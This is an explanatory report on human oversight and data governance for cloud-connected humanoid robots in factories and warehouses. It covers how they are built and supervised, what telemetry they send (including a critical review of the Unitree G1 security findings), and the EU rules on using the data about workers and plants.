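# Human oversight and data governance for cloud-connected robots in factories and warehouses

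## How cloud-connected workplace robots work and who runs them

Cloud-connected workplace robots are mobile machines that handle parts and goods in factories and warehouses while exchanging data with computers elsewhere, usually ones that the robot's maker runs or rents. Many of the newest are humanoids, with two arms and a torso on legs or a wheeled base. The field is called physical AI, meaning AI that controls a machine in the physical world. Human oversight of these robots covers how people watch, correct and stop them. Data governance covers what the robots record and who may use the recordings. The two subjects overlap heavily because the same network link carries camera images out of the plant, new software into it, and a distant person's commands to the robot.

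Unlike the cloud-connected robots in this report, the typical industrial robot is an arm bolted to the floor inside a fence. It repeats a path programmed by an engineer and stops when someone opens the gate. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that more than five million industrial robots now work in factories worldwide, a record, and contrasts these practical machines with the humanoids that get the headlines.

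Newer robots use a policy instead of a programmed path. A policy is a learned model that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output robot actions. Because nobody specifies the trajectory in advance, an engineer cannot tell from the program what the robot's hand will do with a part lying at an unfamiliar angle.

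These robots also work outside safety fences. One job of Hexagon Robotics' AEON humanoid at BMW is to pick up a car spoiler at one line and carry it about a hundred feet to another, the company's president, Arnaud Robert, told Koetsier (2026) in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*. AEON rolls on wheels, while Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility, walks. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility prefers to call such machines "dynamically stable" because "humanoid" is vague. Switching off the power usually puts a fenced robot arm in a safe state, a condition in which it poses no unacceptable risk. Reaching a safe state is more complicated for a dynamically stable robot, which needs active control to stay upright and may fall without power.

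The least visible difference is the robots' constant connection to the cloud. Robots that share a policy, a management system or both form a fleet, and software called the fleet manager assigns them work and tracks their state. Each robot automatically sends out telemetry (data about itself and its surroundings) and receives over-the-air updates, which may contain ordinary software or a whole new policy. A person may also control its movements directly from a distance (teleoperation). A fault in one update can appear in every robot that installs it, which engineers call a correlated failure.

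### One task through the whole loop

Car parts arrive at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, unsorted in large containers, but assembly workers need them in the order the cars come down the line. In June 2026 BMW announced that Figure 03, a humanoid robot from Figure AI, would sort them. According to Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, the robot picks parts out of the containers and places them in a sequencing trolley, and a tugger train or an automated transport robot brings them to the workers. The network steps that follow are a composite, drawn mostly from a car-plant scenario in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, a survey by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), and from the practice of other robot makers, so BMW's own installation may differ.

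The fleet manager assigns the job to a robot with a suitable hand and enough battery. The robot's cameras and joint sensors produce a dense stream of readings. One humanoid dataset in the survey contains colour images, depth, laser ranging, touch, inertial and joint data at 30 readings a second. The policy turns such readings into motion in layers that run at different speeds. A slow layer picks out the right bracket in the container, and faster layers close the fingers on it. In GR00T N1, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, the part that interprets images and language runs 10 times a second and the part that generates actions runs 120 times a second. Figure's Helix combines a slow reasoning layer with a policy that runs 200 times a second and joint control that runs around 1,000 times a second.

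The robot sends short status messages with its position, battery level and progress. If a pallet blocks an aisle, the robot also messages the robots whose routes pass that way. Raw sensor data is far too bulky to exchange continuously, so robots and site servers have to select or compress what they send. Some of this data is later used for training. Robert says AEON gathers training data while it does real work.

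Suppose one bracket is wedged under another and the grasp fails several times. The robot's software halts the attempt and sends a request for help. A supervisor, the person responsible for watching autonomous robots and acting when needed, looks at the camera images and may approve a different plan, steer the arm by teleoperation or send a colleague to the container. Each of these is an intervention, a moment when a person takes over, corrects or stops a robot. In the scenario of Nguyen and colleagues, there must be a traceable record when the supervisor approves a departure from the plan. Hexagon also has a commercial reason to count interventions, because human intervention and cycle time are the two measures it cares about most.

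The failed grasps and the person's correction can become training material. Agility, for example, combines conventional control with remote demonstrations, simulation and reinforcement learning, which refines behaviour through feedback on performance. It trains models in tens of thousands of parallel simulated scenarios on rented Amazon servers, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). The new policy then goes out to the fleet between shifts. In the survey's example, a robot finds a wrist position that reliably seats a difficult clip. After validation, the correction enters the fleet policy, though robots with a different hand need an adapted version. By the next shift, robots that never encountered the wedged bracket may handle it differently, and workers may need to change what they expect of them.

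### What runs on the robot, at the site and in the cloud

Time decides most of this. Moving a computation off the robot speeds it up only if

upload time + remote computing time + download time < computing time on the robot.

Nguyen and colleagues cite a foundation model, a large general-purpose neural network, that runs at 11 hertz on a robot and 32 hertz on a desktop graphics processor. If each cycle finishes before the next begins, a cycle takes about 91 milliseconds on the robot and 31 on the desktop processor. Running the model remotely is therefore faster only if sending data both ways takes less than roughly 60 milliseconds. Remote processing may be worthwhile for interpreting a scene.

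A remote server is a bad place to run balance control. The survey reports simulations by Zhu and colleagues of a humanoid with 37 movable axes. With all whole-body control on a remote server, the robot tolerated a constant delay of 40 milliseconds when balancing and only 3 when walking. Zhu and colleagues then kept the slow, computationally heavy part of the calculation on the server and moved the urgent feedback to the robot, which raised the limits to 90 milliseconds for balancing and 25 for walking. Those margins are still small, and real networks have variable delays and drop out altogether, so state estimation, balance and joint control stay on the robot. The policy often runs there too. Siemens says that HMND 01, a wheeled humanoid from the British company Humanoid, has an onboard NVIDIA computer to run its policy.

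A server at the site can host larger models and the fleet manager, connected to the robots over Wi-Fi or a private cellular network. Companies use "edge" for both this server and the computer inside the robot, which causes some confusion. Some fleet managers run in the cloud instead, such as Agility's Arc, according to the company's description on Business Wire. Training, large simulations and preparing updates can wait for minutes or days, so they suit the cloud.

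Engineers keep a robot's safety functions separate from its learned policy. A safety function is one whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping when a person comes close. The policy's outputs are too varied for anyone to check them all, it shares a computer with heavy workloads that may stall, and its maker replaces it often. If the protective stop depended on the policy, every retraining would put the safety evidence in doubt.

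NVIDIA's IGX Thor module contains a "safety island", a processor with its own power, clock and connections, isolated from the main AI computing. In one configuration, AI applications also run in one virtual machine and safety-critical functions in another, under a separate real-time operating system. Agility plans to standardise on this hardware. Its co-founder Jonathan Hurst says that safety decisions remain on the robot and that the independent safety system can intervene without a cloud connection, while Arc handles coordination and workflow.

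However, NVIDIA also offers a design in which learned models can affect a robot's protection. Fixed cameras around a warehouse use AI to track people and vehicles. In NVIDIA's example, an autonomous forklift loads a trailer, where its onboard sensors tend to mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles. When the cameras show nobody in the loading area, a controller on the safety island temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard protection. It restores the protection once a worker steps in, or when a monitoring program detects a blocked camera or failing light. The certification company TÜV Rheinland inspected the concept, but it still provides a different kind of assurance from a switch on a gate, because whether the onboard protection is active depends partly on a learned model having detected everyone.

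### The parties and what each controls

A single robot on a warehouse floor may answer to half a dozen organisations and people. The usual division is roughly as follows.

| Party | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Body, onboard software, usually the policy and its updates | Agility, Figure AI, Hexagon Robotics |
| Model supplier | The base model from which the maker builds a policy | NVIDIA with GR00T |
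| Cloud operator | Servers and storage for training or fleet software | Amazon Web Services |
| Integrator | Adaptation of the robot to a particular site and task, including links to conveyors and plant systems | Zion Solutions, Siemens |
| Employer | Where and whether robots work, the site network, staffing and training | BMW, GXO |
| On-site supervisor | Starting, stopping, clearing faults, entry to the robot's area | A shift lead |
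| Remote operator | Replies to help requests, movements during teleoperation | Maker's or employer's staff |
| Nearby worker | Own position and the emergency stop, perhaps simple instructions | An assembly worker |

In practice, one company can fill several roles. Agility builds Digit, trains its skills and supplies Arc, and it may own the robot too. Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that the company's securities filing sets out a rental of about $8,500 a month for the coming Digit 5, which includes software and maintenance and leaves ownership with Agility. Customers can instead buy the robot for about $200,000 and then pay roughly $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, so they still depend on Agility for what the robot does after the sale.

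Integrators range from specialists to large industrial companies. Robotics 24/7's *10 humanoid robot companies preparing for commercial deployment* reports that Zion Solutions helped Agility with deployments. When Humanoid brought HMND 01 into a Siemens logistics operation, Siemens hosted the robot and supplied control interfaces, fleet management and industrial networking, while NVIDIA provided the onboard computer and simulation tools. NVIDIA is also more involved in the safety process than a component supplier normally would be. It runs an accredited laboratory that inspects how robot makers have built its safety platform into their products, and the maker then takes the inspection certificate to an outside agency for final certification.

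Responsibility is also divided within the employer's organisation. BMW Group found at Spartanburg that it needed to involve production IT, occupational safety, process management and shop-floor logistics early. The people on shift have narrower powers and different information. A remote operator has only camera feeds and telemetry. An on-site supervisor can see a colleague crouching behind a trolley, but may be unable to tell which version of the policy the robot is running.

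### Deployment in late 2026

Companies publish hours, orders and plans more readily than the number of robots working on a given day. The market researcher Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year so far, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, so the total is a poor guide to how many humanoids work in factories.

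Agility has some of the best documented commercial work. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, belonging to the logistics company GXO, its robot Digit lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and sets them on conveyors. GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes. Agility also names the parts maker Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm as commercial customers. It reports 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites, but Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* refers to "deployment commitments across nine customer facilities". A commitment doesn't necessarily mean that a robot is already working at the site, so nine is better treated as an upper limit on the number of active sites.

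Agility's net sales in 2025 were $1.8 million, enough to rent about 18 robots for a year at the planned Digit 5 price. The comparison is crude because earlier contracts may have had different prices, but it suggests tens of robots rather than thousands. The filing projects around 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027.

BMW has completed its first humanoid robot project, a pilot at Spartanburg. According to BMW Group, over ten months in 2025 Figure 02 placed sheet-metal parts for welding, moved more than 90,000 components and contributed to over 30,000 cars. The company says the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and ran for about 1,250 hours. That is only 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks, so the robot either joined the full schedule late or was idle for a good part of it. The pilot is solid evidence that the robot can do one repetitive task, but much weaker evidence that it can operate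 continuously. The Figure 03 sorting job is a new project that follows from this pilot.

BMW is still testing the AEON robot in Leipzig. Its procedure starts with an assessment on paper, followed by laboratory trials, a short test in the plant and then a pilot. AEON had its first plant test in December 2025. Another was planned to start in April 2026, and the pilot, in battery assembly and component manufacturing, was due to start that summer. Autohaus' *Einmal beibringen, überall können* reported the start of the next test phase and preparations for wider use.

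Siemens's work with Humanoid also looks like a trial against set targets, although Siemens calls it a deployment. HMND 01 moved 60 totes an hour, ran for more than eight hours and succeeded in over 90 percent of its autonomous pick-and-place attempts. At that pace, a success rate just above 90 percent would mean up to six failures an hour. That is respectable for a demonstration, but a supervisor with twenty such robots could have to deal with as many as 120 failures an hour, unless the robots recover from most of them unaided.

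The largest fleets are still only planned. GXO and the robot maker Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Hexagon's plan with Schaeffler could also reach 1,000 robots. Koetsier's title places them in one factory, but Robert describes a fleet spread across several in the interview. Agility also has agreements for a pilot with the farm-equipment maker AGCO and for two more GXO sites, all of which should begin in 2027.

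In June 2026, China's industry ministry and state assets regulator launched a programme to deploy humanoid robots regularly in representative settings by the end of the year, with deployment capacity at the scale of 10,000 units, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). That figure refers to capacity, not robots in use, and the programme also covers settings other than factories. In its August draft guideline, the ministry calls for common methods of grading humanoids' abilities and a unique identifier for each machine, which would make later counts easier to trust.

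Few of these robots work directly beside people yet. Agility says its deployed humanoids have operated in safeguarded workcells, which separate employees from a moving or falling machine. At Siemens, HMND 01 placed containers for human operators, so people and the robot shared at least a handover point. BMW chose the Spartanburg body shop partly because it was already highly automated and its staff were used to new machinery. Agility aims to rely less on barriers with Digit 5, which it is designing to detect people and then avoid them, stop or sit down. It expects to deliver Digit 5 to early customers in the first half of 2027.

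## What the robots record and where the data go

A humanoid robot mostly films totes and conveyors when it works in a safeguarded workcell, but outside the cell it also films the people around it. Its recordings range from battery readings of a few bytes to hours of video. They differ in what engineers use them for, how often they leave the robot and whose privacy they put at risk.

### Kinds of robot data

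The table gives the usual pattern. Individual products vary, and the maker's settings matter more than the sensor itself.

| Kind of data | Main use | When it usually leaves the robot | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and motor state | Balance, control, detecting wear | As summaries, every few seconds or minutes | Weight of parts, working rhythm |
| Faults and safety events | Maintenance, investigating incidents | When they occur | Falls, collisions, reliability of the line |
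| Camera and depth images | Perception, training | As selected clips, or live during remote help | Faces, badges, screens, products and processes |
| Audio | Voice commands, inspecting machinery | When a cloud service processes it, or in a diagnostic log | Conversations, machine condition |
| Maps and positions | Navigation, traffic control | Positions often, maps when they change | Plant layout, restricted areas |
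| Task outcomes | Assigning work, measuring performance | After each task | Production volume, pace of nearby workers |
| Recordings of interventions | Reviewing failures, retraining | Live during the intervention, then as a stored file | The operator's speed and mistakes, plus everything on camera |

The numerical data are more sensitive than they look. The torque in a robot's elbow indicates roughly how much a part weighs. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech technical university institute CIIRC CTU, warns that motor and motion data collected over a long period can expose a building's layout and operating routines. Task outcomes can also measure the work of people who never appear on camera. For example, a robot that logs a 40-second wait for every tote from a human packer is also recording how long the packer takes.

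A fleet manager uses short status messages that don't need to include images. One format for these messages is *VDA5050State* in ROS, a widely used open-source robot software system. It identifies the current order and records whether the vehicle is moving. The format follows VDA's interface between mobile robots and fleet control. VDA is the German car industry association. The version of the interface that VDA (2026) published in March has separate parts for orders, maps, robot state and planned paths, so a site can handle each differently.

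Makers want more data than this to diagnose problems. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* describes three groups of data from Spot, the company's four-legged robot for inspecting industrial sites. The robot sends "performance metrics" to the company automatically whenever it is online. These cover distance walked, falls, collisions, faults and the rough structure of maps, but exclude images, audio and detailed 3D scans. "Service logs" contain raw sensor data and may include images and sound, and the customer chooses whether to send them automatically or only on request. The third group is inspection results in the company's optional cloud service. Company staff open these results only with the customer's permission.

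Customers can read the metrics, which are fairly harmless, but not the service logs, which Boston Dynamics encrypts to protect details of the robot's internal systems. Customers therefore have to decide whether to send the logs, the most revealing files, without seeing what they contain.

### Why most video stays at the site

Video accounts for nearly all the volume. Suppose the cameras on one robot together produce 20 megabits a second after compression:

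20 Mbit/s ÷ 8 = 2.5 MB/s

2.5 MB/s × 3,600 seconds = 9 GB an hour

9 GB × 8 hours = 72 GB per shift

72 GB × 100 robots = 7.2 TB per shift

The figure of 20 Mbit/s is illustrative but not excessive, since a single full-HD colour camera taking 30 images a second produces about 1,500 Mbit/s before compression. Even so, uploading everything as the robots record it would take 2 Gbit/s of outgoing capacity for the whole shift. Keeping six months of it, at one shift a day and five days a week, would take more than 900 TB. Almost all of that video would show robots doing the same job correctly, so it would be of little use for training a policy.

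Firms therefore filter the data on site. *Filter at the edge*, documentation from the robotics software company Viam, describes three methods: record less often, use a model on the machine to select which frames to keep, or record everything locally and upload only under set conditions. The last method is useful for capturing failures. The robot keeps only the last few minutes of video, and when a grasp fails or a person intervenes, it saves the footage from just before and after.

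Stanford HAI's *Solving Robot Loading Problem* describes an algorithm that decides what a robot uploads by weighing the available bandwidth, the size of the transfer and the novelty of the images. The ideal was to upload 1 percent of a robot's visual data for each day's retraining, which would cut the 100-robot fleet's 7.2 TB to 72 GB. But 1 percent of an hour is only 36 seconds. At six failures an hour, the upper limit for HMND 01 at Siemens, that leaves six seconds of video per failure, hardly enough to see what went wrong. The 1 percent target is much easier to meet once a robot seldom fails.

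How soon data are needed matters as well as how much there is. A supervisor trying to free a stuck arm needs data from the robot immediately, but a recording of a failed grasp that will be used for training can be uploaded later, during the night shift. Foxglove's *Best practices for recording and uploading robotics data* advises companies to reserve network capacity for remote assistance and teleoperation. In a setup described in Robotics Center's *Why Cloud + Robot*, a server at the site saves the observations and actions from each finished task on a local disk, and a background program uploads them at a limited speed.

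Filtering limits what can be learned from the data, because a trigger catches only the failures that somebody anticipated. A robot that leaves a small scratch on every part may record a whole shift without a fault. Uploading a small random sample of ordinary work helps catch such failures, but it also sends out images of people on days when nothing went wrong.

### The Unitree G1 assessment

Makers describe their data flows in general terms, and outsiders can rarely check them. The most detailed public examination of a humanoid covers the G1, a relatively cheap model from the Chinese company Unitree. It appears in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) and a shorter brief, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025). The G1 is not a typical factory robot. In 2025, 74 percent of Unitree's humanoid sales went to universities, research institutions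 and individual developers, according to a Tech Times article summarised in *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (Humanoid Guide, 2026).

The G1 encrypts its telemetry, so someone watching the network sees only where the data go and how much is sent. Mayoral-Vilches gained access to the robot's computer and attached a probe to SSL_write, the function a program calls to encrypt and send data, to copy the messages just before encryption. He captured data for ten minutes on 9 September 2025.

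The robot was configured to send a status report every five minutes. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes long and contained battery voltages, currents and temperatures, the robot's tilt and heading, the position and temperature of its joints, a list of running programs, and the load on its processor and memory. An eight-hour shift of these reports comes to less than half a megabyte.

The messages went to two internet addresses that Mayoral-Vilches places in China. The robot connected within five seconds of starting and reconnected automatically after an interruption. Its configuration files listed one server for China and a different default server with "global" in its name, so it is unclear where the default server is located.

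Mayoral-Vilches found no notice of the transmission, no request for consent, no way to opt out and no light or sound to show that the robot was recording. He also reports finding no evidence of a privacy policy. That is too broad a claim about the company, which has published one policy for its website and app and another for the Unitree Go app. The Unitree Go policy lists Wi-Fi details, serial numbers and firmware versions as data collected during pairing and updates. Neither policy shows that a G1 owner would have learned that the robot sent a report on every joint every five minutes.

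Mayoral-Vilches draws conclusions that go well beyond these messages. He found more than 40 data streams circulating inside the robot, including microphone sound, camera video, laser scans and position. He also found a software library that can stream video to Amazon's cloud. From these he concludes that deploying a G1 is equivalent to installing a foreign intelligence platform. But data can circulate inside the robot without being sent to its maker, and according to the shorter brief, the limited inspection could not confirm that these channels were part of the telemetry.

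The traffic figures don't settle the matter either. Mayoral-Vilches gives a rate of about 1.03 Mbit/s to the main server, which would be enough for modest video. He also gives the total for the ten minutes as 187,378 bytes, and that works out at

187,378 × 8 ÷ 600 = about 2,500 bits a second,

roughly 400 times less. Both figures cannot be right as averages for the same capture. If the byte count is correct, the connection carried far too little for video, although very heavily compressed speech would fit. Three status reports would account for only about 14 kilobytes, however, so the robot either reported more often than every five minutes or sent other messages too. The G1's chat program also had its own connection to a different server, which the byte count leaves out. The ten minutes are good evidence of regular machine telemetry and no evidence that pictures or sound left the robot,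 but they can't rule it out.

Alias Robotics, the company Mayoral-Vilches founded, sells robot security, so it has a commercial interest in alarming conclusions. Both papers argue that humanoids need AI-based defences of the kind Alias develops. Mayoral-Vilches was nonetheless generous about other parts of the design, rating the robot's overall security B+ and calling its architecture probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot. The commercial interest doesn't make the captured messages less credible, but it is a reason to assess them separately from the rhetoric around them. CIIRC CTU takes a similar view, noting that the direct evidence rests mainly on these two papers and that nobody has replicated it at scale across firmware versions.

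Unitree responded on 29 September 2025. According to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), the company said its robots work offline by default and go online only after the customer sets up and authorises a connection. It said they may then send basic information, such as the serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. Unitree also said it collects no private or sensitive data without authorisation and would improve how it manages permissions.

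This reply partly fits the capture. Battery and joint readings could reasonably count as health status, and a G1 can connect after starting only if somebody has given it a network. The two sides still disagree about where the servers are and whether joining a network amounts to informed permission for telemetry. Unitree also said it had completed most of its fixes, but these mainly addressed a Bluetooth flaw that let attackers take over the robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) quotes Mayoral-Vilches complaining that Unitree had ignored earlier disclosures and repeated attempts to reach it.

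Unitree's handling of such reports has since improved. In 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found new ways to take over a G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Unitree closed a hole in its cloud service by early August and paid Laflamme $5,000, and that he praised its cooperation. Fixing the robot's own software took longer. *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (SC Media, 2026) reports that on 27 August nobody had publicly verified a fixed version.

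None of these repairs dealt with the five-minute reports. In September 2026, Humanoid Guide still described the telemetry as disputed, with no independent audit of the whole platform to settle the question. The same article attributes to Alias the claim that the G1 regularly transmitted audio and video, but omits the original caveat. By then American buyers also faced an import ban on new foreign-made models, reported in July by Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

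### Ways to send less and what they cost

**Local processing** keeps the raw recording near the robot and sends out only a result. A server at the site can turn a spoken instruction into text, or a camera image into "aisle blocked by pallet". CIIRC CTU recommends running language and vision models this way for the G1. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* (Ando), the site server also filters private information before anything reaches the cloud. The employer has to buy and maintain that server, and the maker's engineers lose the evidence behind a wrong result. If the "pallet" was in fact a kneeling worker, the text won't help them find out why the system got it wrong.

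**Outbound allow-lists** are firewall rules that let a robot contact only approved destinations. CIIRC CTU advises blocking everything by default and sending approved traffic through a controlled gateway. It also recommends recording the robot's traffic during acceptance tests, so that staff know what normal traffic looks like. But the G1's telemetry and update programs connected to the same servers, so blocking those addresses would probably stop security fixes as well. An allow-list also doesn't control what the robot sends to approved destinations. An approved encrypted connection could carry battery readings or video, though a sudden jump from kilobytes to gigabytes is easy to notice.

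Complete disconnection gives much stronger protection, but it rules out remote help and over-the-air updates, and some data may still reach the manufacturer. Spot works without internet access, yet Boston Dynamics requires customers to connect the control tablet periodically to the robot and then to the internet, which delivers the diagnostic data later. Owners could try to remove the telemetry software instead, but on the G1 a supervising program restarts any process the owner stops, and CIIRC CTU points out that unauthorised modification voids the warranty.

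**Blurring** hides faces, badges or screens in the copy that leaves the site, while the robot works from the clear image. It depends on a detector finding every face, and colleagues may still recognise someone from their clothing, workstation and shift. Blurring can also remove details that engineers need when they investigate why a robot failed to notice a person, and a policy trained mostly on blurred figures may perform worse around real people. Blurring only the face is a reasonable compromise for most tasks, but it hides the direction of a worker's gaze, which could help a robot predict where the worker will step.

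Retention limits reduce how much an intruder or a curious manager can find. Boston Dynamics deletes service logs six months after upload unless it still needs them for a service request or to improve performance, which is a broad exception. It keeps performance metrics for as long as they are useful. Short limits make slow faults harder to trace, because when a joint wears out over a year, the logs showing the early signs have already been deleted. Engineers also have fewer records of past failures to test a new policy on. Sites can keep incident recordings longer and delete routine footage within days. Deleting a recording does not remove what a policy has already learned from it.

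**Separate channels** for safety and training data let an employer refuse to share training video without also losing safety reports, a problem the other measures don't solve. Reports of falls, collisions and protective stops are small, and the maker needs them quickly because the same fault may affect other customers. Training video is large, can wait, and is what an employer is most likely to refuse to share. Boston Dynamics partly separates the two by excluding images from its metrics, but those metrics combine reports of falls and collisions with data on how people use the control tablet. An Enterprise customer who disables the metrics also stops the automatic reports of falls.

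Separated records are difficult for investigators to recombine. Ando proposes that every action a model suggests carry an identifier linking it to the model version, the site and the relevant log. An engineer could then start from a collision report and request the matching video, unless the site has already deleted it.

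## Who may use data about workers and plants

Permission to use a robot's recordings for one purpose doesn't carry over to other purposes. Suppose a humanoid robot in a German factory is loading parts into a trolley when a worker leans across to straighten one. The robot's cameras record 20 seconds of video showing the worker's face and hands and the shape of the part. The robot immediately uses the images to avoid hitting the worker. Later, an engineer might watch the clip to find out why the robot dropped something, the robot's maker might use it to train a policy for all its customers, and a manager might use it to judge how fast the worker works.

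### One recording and four uses

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. The clip counts even if nobody has attached a name to it, because colleagues would recognise the worker. Anyone who processes such information needs a legal basis. The most likely ones here are a legal obligation or "legitimate interests". Legitimate interests means the company has a real need, uses only the data required to meet it, and can show that the worker's interests don't outweigh its own.

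Preventing collisions is the easiest use of worker data to justify, because employers have a legal duty to keep people safe and a robot has to detect people to avoid them. But the robot needs the images only for a moment, so an employer whose robots store every frame for a month needs a separate reason to keep them.

To investigate a fault, a company has to keep the clip, so the rule of purpose limitation applies. The company must decide why it is collecting data when it collects them, and it may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. Investigating a fault is usually compatible with running the robot safely, provided that few people can open the file and the company deletes it afterwards. If somebody was hurt, the company may have to keep the clip longer as evidence.

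The engineer's location can cause more trouble than the purpose. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area, and regulators count remote viewing of video by a separate company abroad as a transfer, so a live help session can be one. The simplest solution is a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately. Japan and South Korea have one, China has none, and the 2023 decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the Data Privacy Framework. Where no decision applies, the employer and the maker normally sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses and assess whether local surveillance laws would undermine them.

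A robot maker that examines a fault on the employer's instructions is a "processor", but it becomes a "controller" when it uses the data to train a shared policy for its own product. A controller decides why and how to use the data and needs its own legal basis. The employer also has to justify handing over a clip of a worker. Whether training is compatible with the original purpose depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, what the worker could expect, how sensitive the data are, what the consequences may be and what safeguards exist. A blurred clip used to teach robots to keep their hands away from people has a decent chance of passing this test, and a much better one than a clip used to teach a robot the worker's technique so that it can take over the job.

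Using safety footage to judge a worker's performance is usually incompatible with the reason for recording it. The employer could declare performance measurement as a purpose from the start, but would then have to explain why it needs video when a count of finished trolleys might be enough. The GDPR also generally prohibits fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, such as dismissal.

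Before recording starts, the employer must tell workers the purposes, the legal basis, who receives the data, how long the data will be kept and whether they leave the EEA. It must tell them again before adding a new purpose. An employer can describe only the data flows it knows about, so undisclosed telemetry like that alleged on the Unitree G1 creates a legal problem for the buyer as well. The employer will almost certainly also need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of necessity, risks and safeguards that the GDPR requires before any processing likely to pose a high risk to people. Regulators' signs of high risk include systematic monitoring, new technology and people in a weak position, such as employees, and a walking robot with cameras in a factory meets all three.

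Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and someone who depends on an employer for wages can rarely refuse freely. European regulators therefore consider consent unsuitable for most data processing at work. It is also impractical, because workers can withdraw it at any time and cameras may record colleagues who have not consented. Consent is more credible when an employer pays volunteers to demonstrate tasks in a separate area and anyone who declines keeps their ordinary job on the same terms.

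### Works councils and software that manages people

German employers also have to negotiate with the works council, a body that employees elect to represent them at their workplace. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technology that monitors behaviour or performance, so the employer can't introduce such technology without the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board. German courts apply this to any device capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer intends. A robot that stores video clearly qualifies, and a log without pictures may qualify if a manager can match it to the shift roster. It is less clear whether a camera qualifies if its images never leave the robot's working memory.

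Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) warns that these rights can significantly affect a project's timetable. At the machine maker Eickhoff, it took about a year from the first meeting to sign a framework agreement on AI, according to RUB/IGM's *Finalisation of the framework works agreement on AI at Gebr. Eickhoff* (2026). That is longer than BMW's ten-month pilot in Spartanburg, although a framework agreement should make later projects quicker. RUB/IGM, a cooperation centre between Ruhr University Bochum and the metalworkers' union IG Metall, presents the union's position as being that companies must not be the only ones to shape AI, and that works councils need to understand the technology to protect working conditions and data.

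An agreement with the works council could let robots use data about workers to avoid collisions without storing it, let engineers open clips of faults with a council member present, and prohibit performance scoring. But it can't lower the GDPR's standards. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in December 2024, in a case about a German employer that had moved staff data to a server in the United States.

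The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those intended to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A fleet manager that assigns totes only to robots falls outside this category, but it would be high-risk if it also sent urgent orders to the human packers it had rated fastest. AI that uses a robot's log of 40-second waits to score the packer who caused them is also high-risk.

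The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, an employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Systems already on the market by that date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, according to the copy of the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Robot makers replace policies often, so there will probably be disputes over which updates count as significant. The ban on AI that infers workers' emotions has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

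An employer can also take on the maker's duties by accident. If a maker sells a robot for moving goods and the employer repurposes the robot's AI to rate staff, the employer becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system. The original maker must then supply documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the system into a high-risk one. Makers therefore have a reason to include this restriction in their contracts.

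### What a factory can demand under the Data Act

Much of what a robot records concerns the plant more than any person. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives the user of a connected product a right to the data it generates. A factory can have this right even if it rents the robot from the maker. The maker must provide readily available data free of charge, in a machine-readable format and, where feasible, continuously. The factory can also have the data sent to another company, such as an independent repair firm, but may not use the data to develop a competing robot.

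The right covers raw and lightly processed data, plus the information needed to interpret them. A factory can ask for joint readings and fault codes, but not for the trained policy, because the maker derived it from the data through substantial further work. It is less clear whether the right covers camera video, because the Act's explanatory text excludes audiovisual content of the kind that copyright often protects. The employer still needs a legal basis under the GDPR to receive data that identify workers.

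To protect trade secrets, the maker can insist on confidentiality measures and withhold the data if the factory doesn't agree to them or breaks them. It can refuse outright only in exceptional cases, where it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely despite the measures, and it must notify the authorities. A European customer who asked for the sensor readings in Spot's encrypted service logs would have a reasonable case, and Boston Dynamics would have to justify a refusal in writing.

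Data from the robot can also reveal a factory's secrets, such as the order in which it fits parts. The Act allows a maker to use non-personal data from the robot only under a contract with the user, and it restricts sharing that data with others. It also makes some unfair data terms unenforceable when one company imposes them on another. A European factory therefore has more bargaining power over the right to train models on its data than it might assume from the maker's standard contract.

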